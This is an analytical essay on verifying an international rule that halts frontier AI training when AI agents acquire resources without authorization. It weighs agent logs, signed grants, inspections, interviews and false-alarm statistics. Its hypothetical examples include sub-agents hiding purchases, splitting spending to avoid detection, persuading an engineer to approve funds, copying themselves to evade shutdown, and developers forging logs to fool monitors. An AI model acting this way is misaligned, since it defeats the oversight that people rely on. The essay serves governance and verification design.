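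The state that didn't build the device will also suspect it of hidden functions. The seismic designers proposed that one side build several devices and the other take some of them apart. Suppose the builder supplies 20 recorders, and the other side picks ten at random to dismantle and installs the rest. If three contain a hidden function, the chance that all three escape is

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) ≈ 0.11

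Taking the devices apart will expose a hidden function only if the inspectors recognize it, which is far from certain with a modern chip. Johnston and Warner (2020) report in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* that nuclear safeguards often include measures that look secure but would do little against a determined adversary. Both states should pay skilled attackers to try to defeat a recorder before relying on it.

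### Why a log is weaker than a seismometer

An agent log records events in software, and the developer under suspicion may control all of that software. It can run a false harness beside a genuine recorder and feed the recorder invented tool calls with almost no effort. A seismometer is harder to fool because an explosion shakes the ground whether or not the host country cooperates. To deceive an intact sensor, the host would have to fake an earthquake or muffle the explosion.

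A camera that signs its images will produce a valid signature even when someone has placed a photograph in front of the lens. Inspectors can test for this by changing the lighting in the room and checking that the picture changes too. The only equally simple test for whether a tool call happened is to check with the system that received it.

The events also differ in size and place. A seismic network detects explosions, whereas an agent can copy a password without any effect outside one computer, then use it from a machine the inspector doesn't know about. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, supports verification modelled partly on arms control but expects the arms-control record to offer only limited guidance, because AI models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognize a test.

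Power use and network traffic in a data centre are physical effects of computing, so a developer can't change them by editing a log. But measuring them can't show whether an engineer approved a $900 server.

### People who would have to keep the secret

Inspectors can make up for some weaknesses in the technology by visiting the data centre. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. An inspector who arrives unannounced could compare the running recorder with the approved version, check its seals, and have the agent make a purchase while both states watch. But a surprise visit requires a right of entry. Under European nuclear safeguards, according to *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), the European Commission can deal directly with the companies that run facilities, while the IAEA has to work through governments. A halt inspector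 with only the IAEA's rights would have to work through the government under suspicion.

Forging a document is also easier than coaching everyone named in it to support the forgery. An inspector could separately interview the engineer who supposedly approved the extra $5,000, the person who ran the authorization server that day and the account manager at the cloud provider. The developer could coach them, but their accounts would have to agree on where each of them was, what the request looked like and why it was approved.

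The number of people involved matters a great deal. Suppose each person in a conspiracy has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

That gives about a 6% chance that someone talks if three people are involved, and 64% if 50 are. Changing the developer's grants, the cloud provider's bills and the bank's records would involve more people than changing one log. A government could keep the group small by giving the work to an intelligence agency, whose staff are also less likely to talk.

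Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews, which have strong precedents, to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because the result depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. An employee who gave evidence to a rival state could be prosecuted as a spy, so the agreement would have to name a lawful recipient and limit what people can report. It would also have to protect them from their employer and their own government, but the promise of protection would come from the same government that ordered the forgery.

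These checks can deter forgery without making it impossible. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a treaty to a frozen river that each side has promised not to cross. How thin the ice must be to keep people off depends on how deep the water is and what they want on the other side. Similarly, how likely detection must be to deter forgery depends on the penalty and on what the forger would gain. A government could gain a great deal by avoiding a halt to frontier training, so a small chance of exposure probably wouldn't deter it. Penalizing forgery more heavily than the original breach would help.

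### Where agent logs fit in existing verification plans

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed plan for verifying AI agreements between states. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, designed to oversee the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Each layer could help test an agent's log, though the log is not itself one of the layers.

| Layer | How it could help test an agent's log |
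|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Check whether the declared model produced the outputs in a transcript |
| Network taps between chips | Find computing that doesn't match the declared work |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Find large amounts of undeclared computing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let an employee report a backdated grant |
| Interviews | Compare a grant with the memory of the person who supposedly approved it |
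| National intelligence | Find purchases or accounts that the log omits |

The layers are poorly suited to small acquisitions. A tap between AI chips might not capture an order that the harness sends to a cloud provider, so a halt inspector would also need a tap on the data centre's outside connection. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

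Scher and Thiergart organize their survey around three goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and verifying that model evaluations are authentic. The second would be very useful after a halt trigger had fired, because other states would want to know that training had stopped, but it would do little to show whether an agent's purchase should have fired the trigger. They also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. That might prevent some unauthorized acquisitions, but an inspector would still need evidence of what the agents did.

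The third report, by Shih and colleagues, appeared on November 24, 2026. Its three approaches could all involve agent logs, since an inspector can read a log, a developer can prove facts about it, and a data centre can contain the equipment that records it. The report also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. This matters for the recording equipment because one country would otherwise have to buy it from the other.

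None of the three reports makes signed delegation records one of its main mechanisms. Other proposals come closer. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are hard to falsify, alongside hardware attestation and whistleblower protections. Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and wants someone besides the developer to have them. These records would contain most of what an agent log does, but not who permitted each action, so they couldn't distinguish an authorized purchase from an unauthorized one.

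Delegation records could be added to a larger verification scheme. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that would combine verification hardware in data centres with a separate, shared data centre that both states have checked. The shared centre could compare grants, logs and bills without giving either state the raw records. The hardware and the shared centre would both take time to build.

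*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers and precedents would let states close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. Exchanging checkpoints of grant logs would be a sensible first step, because it needs no new chips and reveals no purchases. The exchange also has to start before a dispute arises, since a witness that receives its first checkpoint in December can't show which grants existed in November.

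## Deciding whether the halt trigger has been met

Even if every checkpoint matches and nobody has forged or backdated a grant, the inspector still has to decide whether to stop a training run based on $17,000 of cloud bills. The first $14,000 satisfies rule T-1, because the operator authorized $10,000 and received a timely report of the other $4,000. The inspector can't yet explain the remaining $3,000 because the providers have sent only their totals.

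These records are not enough to decide whether the developer's claim is true. But the training run has to either stop or continue, so the agreement needs a rule for missing records. Zhao and colleagues leave it to their readers to decide who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a claim, and whether a gap in the records should ever count as a violation.

### Three rules for a missing record

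An agreement could treat the gap as a violation, ignore it, or order an inspection. The result depends on what the $3,000 really was.

| What the $3,000 was | Gap counts as a violation | Gap is ignored | Gap leads to an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax and servers left running | Wrongful halt | No halt | No halt, after a delay |
| Partly a hidden $900 order | Halt | Missed breach | Halt, after a delay |
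| Nobody can find out, because the itemized bills no longer exist | Halt | No halt | Still undecided |

In the running example, an inspection would find the fourth sub-agent's hidden $900 order, and the trigger would fire unless someone had stolen the sub-agent's credential. Treating the gap as a violation happens to give the same answer here, even though nobody has looked at the bills.

If gaps count as violations, developers will keep careful records and spare copies. During the negotiations, they will also push for a short list of required records, since only required records can count as missing. An honest company could lose a training run because an hour of logs disappeared while it was moving its storage. A rival's intelligence service could cause the same result by deleting the logs.

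Ignoring gaps gives developers a reason to keep poor records. Let *p* be the chance that complete records would prove a breach, *H* the cost of a halt to the developer, and *F* the penalty for losing the records. Keeping the records costs the developer *pH* on average, and losing them costs *F*, so a developer that cares only about money gains by losing them whenever

*F* < *pH*

If gaps have no consequences, *F* is zero and the developer always does better by losing the records. If a halt would cost $1 billion and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its records would prove a breach, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to deter it from losing them. If the developer knows its agents hid something, *p* is close to 1, and only a penalty about as large as the cost of the halt would deter it.

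Ordering an inspection is the best of the three options, but it needs a fallback for records that no longer exist. The fallback could depend on who was supposed to keep them. The developer shouldn't be penalized if a cloud provider lost its own bills. But if the developer lost its log and had also failed to leave an encrypted copy with an outside party, a penalty nearly as severe as a halt seems fair. As in the email case, the lost log would be a separate finding, so the developer would be penalized for the loss without anyone declaring that its agents sought power.

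The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If a country had five large developers and each had one unexplained gap a month, there would be 60 gaps a year. Inspectors would have to choose which gaps to investigate, so they need to know how much evidence a gap provides.

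### How much a flag proves

Suppose 5% of developers hide an unauthorized acquisition, and a check of developers' records flags 90% of them. How useful a flag is depends on how often the check also flags honest developers. The table assumes 1,000 developers, far more than actually train frontier models, so that the counts are whole numbers.

| Honest developers flagged | Guilty developers flagged (of 50) | Honest developers flagged (of 950) | Chance that a flagged developer is guilty |
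|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 9% | 45 | 86 | 34% |
| 20% | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The check catches guilty developers equally well in every row. But at 20%, four out of five flagged developers are honest, because there are so many more honest developers to flag by mistake.

The 9% comes from real logs. In the experiments with coding agents, 33 of 365 records that nobody had altered would still have misled a reader. Each of those records covered one short run, and a developer has thousands of runs. If an inspector looked at ten runs and each had a 9% chance of a misleading gap, the chance of finding at least one would be

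1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61%

An inspector who treats any gap in any run as suspicious would then flag about 580 of the 950 honest developers. Even if the inspector also caught all 50 guilty ones, only about 8% of the flagged developers would be guilty.

Comparing the log with an outside ledger did much better, with no false alarms in 84 clean records. But with so few records, a check with a true false-alarm rate of 3.5% would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. At that rate, a little under 60% of flagged developers would be hiding something. This estimate assumes that 5% of all developers are hiding something, and nobody knows the real figure. If it were 1%, only 31% of flagged developers would be hiding something, even if the check flagged just 2% of honest developers.

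Whether a 70% chance of guilt is enough for a halt depends on how bad each mistake would be. At 70%, halting on a flag makes sense if letting a guilty developer continue is at least 0.42 times as bad as stopping an innocent one. At 19%, the ratio must be at least 4.2. People would probably disagree most about this comparison. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and a government that thought hidden acquisitions were an early sign of such a disaster could accept many wrongful halts, while one that saw most of them as bookkeeping errors would want much stronger proof.

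### Records that count against their author

The developer's log shows that the agents went $4,000 over budget and shows no purchases beyond $14,000. The inspector should be much more confident that the agents overspent than that they made no further purchases.

Almost any developer, honest or not, would produce a log in which its agents obeyed the rules, so a clean log does little to separate the honest from the dishonest. Suppose that out of 1,000 developers, all 950 honest ones have clean logs, and so do 45 of the 50 that hid something. The chance that a developer with a clean log hid something is 45/995, or 4.5%, barely below the inspector's initial 5%. The other five have logs that show the violation, perhaps because the harness recorded the purchase before anyone thought of removing it. Such an entry is close to conclusive, because an honest developer has no reason to invent one. Zhao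 and colleagues' proofs depend on the same assumption.

A confession in the log can be false. If one company's breach stops frontier training everywhere, a company that is falling behind could gain by confessing to a breach that never happened, because the halt would stop the leader's training too. An intruder or a resentful employee could also plant an entry. The inspector should therefore look for a matching bill or sign-in record before acting on a confession. Even a true confession isn't evidence that the rest of the log is complete, since a developer might admit to a small overrun to make its log look candid.

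Developers will stop making admissions if every admission leads to a halt. Rule T-1 avoids this for prompt reports. But after the 72-hour deadline, a developer that discovers a hidden order has nothing to gain by reporting it. The agreement could therefore offer a much shorter halt to a developer that comes forward before an inquiry begins. The same problem affects the incident channel between the United States and China. EconoTimes reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Neither side will send many warnings if the other uses them as grounds for a halt.

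### Dangerous acquisitions that pass the test

Even perfect records only answer the question that the rule asks, and some dangerous acquisitions are both authorized and reported.

The easiest way around the trigger is a blanket grant. An engineer could sign a grant every Monday that lets all the company's agents acquire whatever their tasks require. No acquisition could then break T-1, however large. The parties could count a grant only if it names a type of resource, a maximum amount and an expiry date, but the developer could still set a $1 million maximum for a $10,000 job. The parties could also disregard any grant above, say, three times what the agents spent in the previous quarter. That would rule out the $1 million grant, but it would also rule out grants for legitimate projects that suddenly grew, and a company that already spent heavily would still have a high limit.

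A second problem is that the person giving the order may want the dangerous result. A company or a government could tell its agents to gather computing power, break into foreign networks and set up copies of themselves on the machines they captured. The agents would have permission and would report every step, so the developer's claim would be supported under T-1. Requiring human approval wouldn't help, because a human would have approved the order. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that people must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but it has the same limit. It is also vague, since neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

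For such cases the agreement needs limits that apply no matter who gave permission. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allows concentrations of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An inspector can check either limit without knowing what anyone authorized. The draft halts large training runs from the start, rather than only after an agent misbehaves.

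Fixed limits also have weaknesses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and that algorithms improve each year, so the same amount of training compute produces more capable models. Their draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, where a government would most likely put agents it had ordered to gather power.

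An agreement could instead stop training once tests showed that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down, whether or not it had ever done so. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered the science of such tests too immature to verify many important properties of a model. A test of ability would also halt developers whose agents had never misbehaved. Some governments would want that result, but others would see it as a reason not to sign.

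Persuasion is harder to deal with. The fourth sub-agent could tell the engineer that the load test will fail unless it gets another $5,000. If she approves the request, the grant is valid. Careless reading contributes to this problem, but even a careful reader can be misled. The agreement could require a second approver who hasn't talked to the agent, and could cancel any grant that an agent obtained with a false statement. The inspector could then compare the agent's message with the test results. That comparison wouldn't work if everything the agent said was true but it left out the one fact that mattered, or if it made its case gradually over several months. The records can be identical whether an agent manipulated someone or convinced them with good reasons.

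### Harmless acquisitions that fail it

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a sub-agent renews a $120 server two minutes after its grant expires, and a fault in the mail system delays the report for four days. The purchase was unauthorized, reported late, and above the $100 minimum, so T-1 would require a frontier training run to stop, even though the engineer would gladly have approved the renewal.

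Raising the minimum would remove this case, but it would also hide more of the overspending that agents split into small purchases. The agreement could instead excuse a breach if the operator finds it and the agent gives up what it took within a day. This fits the expired server well, and an agent trying to build up resources would gain little from things it had to return so quickly. But one day is long enough to use a stolen password or move a copy of the agent elsewhere, so the excuse should cover only purchases.

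### Who decides

The host state is best placed to get the records and enforce a halt, but a halt would also hurt it. The accusing state stands to gain from a halt and may see only part of the evidence.

These biases can be useful for the same reason a developer's admissions are. If the host state finds that its own company broke the rule, the accusing state has little reason to doubt it. If the accusing state looks at the records and finds no breach, the host state will gladly agree. The two states need another decider only when the host finds no breach and the accuser still believes there was one. The agreement could therefore let the host state rule first and send a case to a joint body only if the accuser objects.

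Scher and colleagues propose such a body, an Executive Council that would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A challenge inspection would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. That would make the council useless in disputes between them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it. With that rule, a two-member council could stop an inspection only if both countries objected.

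The draft has some safeguards against a one-sided inspection. The inspected and requesting countries must both approve the inspectors, and the host must give them access within 24 hours. The agreement's technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, so each can reach its own conclusion. But the council still can't act if the two conclusions differ.

An agreement could reduce the number of votes by separating the facts from the consequences. A technical panel would decide only whether the records prove that a purchase had no grant and no timely report. If so, the halt would follow automatically. The panel could still split over whether a bill was genuine or a log complete. It would be safer to treat a split as grounds for another inspection than as an acquittal.

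The draft would let a country that lost patience act alone. As a last resort, it could use cyberattacks or even military strikes against a rival if it had credible evidence that the rival was building superintelligence, and the council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days partly in the hope that countries will wait for a ruling first. A halt trigger should keep these measures well away from ordinary breaches, such as the purchase of a $900 server, which don't justify risking a war. "Credible evidence" is also a much lower standard than proof of a purchase.

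The losing state might also leave the agreement. Under the draft, a country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers may fail, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

### Starting with cheaper steps

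The decision matters less if a first finding doesn't lead straight to a halt. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence, in order of severity. Applied to the unexplained $3,000, they might look like this:

| Response | In the budget example | Cost to an innocent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The developer has five days to explain the gap | Some staff time |
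| Focused investigation | The providers send itemized bills, and the inspector interviews the engineer | A few days of disruption |
| More intrusive checks | The inspector reads the agents' full transcripts for the week | Some trade secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The developer switches off some or all of its AI chips during the inquiry | Lost computing time |
| Partial penalty | Training stops for a week | A short delay |

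The five-day deadline for the explanation comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues, which also requires the accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.

To estimate roughly how much these steps could save, suppose that a wrongful halt costs $1 billion and an inspection costs $1 million. If every flag from the check that flags 20% of honest developers led to a halt, 190 innocent developers would lose a total of $190 billion. If every flag instead led to an inspection that also catches 90% of the guilty but wrongly condemns only 2% of the innocent, the 235 inspections would cost $235 million, and about four innocent developers would face a halt. A developer that failed both checks would have a 91% chance of being guilty, compared with 19% after the first check alone.

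However, about 40 of the 50 guilty developers would face a halt instead of 45, and all 50 could keep training during the inspection. The calculation also assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If the same billing error affected both, the inspection would add very little.

Investigations also give developers a reason to keep good records because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an inspected party will take more care if carelessness leads to costly investigations. Nuclear inspectors already use this approach. When a plant's accounts don't add up, the International Atomic Energy Agency often has the operator remeasure its whole stock, which is slow and expensive.

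The first step needs a forum where governments can ask each other questions, and studies of arms control cited by Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts for this. The United States and China have agreed to a new AI dialogue that could be a starting point. It was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

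Gradual responses work poorly in fast-moving cases, because a stolen credential or a hidden copy of an agent could do a lot of damage in five days. The agreement could require the developer to suspend the agents involved and cancel their credentials as soon as a complaint arrives, but let the developer continue training. This would disrupt an innocent developer far less than a halt, although it wouldn't stop a copy that had already left the developer's machines.

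A developer could also exploit the lower steps by repeatedly leaving unexplained gaps, each too small to prompt more than a question. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties that apply with some probability. If each gap that remained unexplained after an investigation halted training for a week, a developer with one such gap a month would lose almost a quarter of the year.
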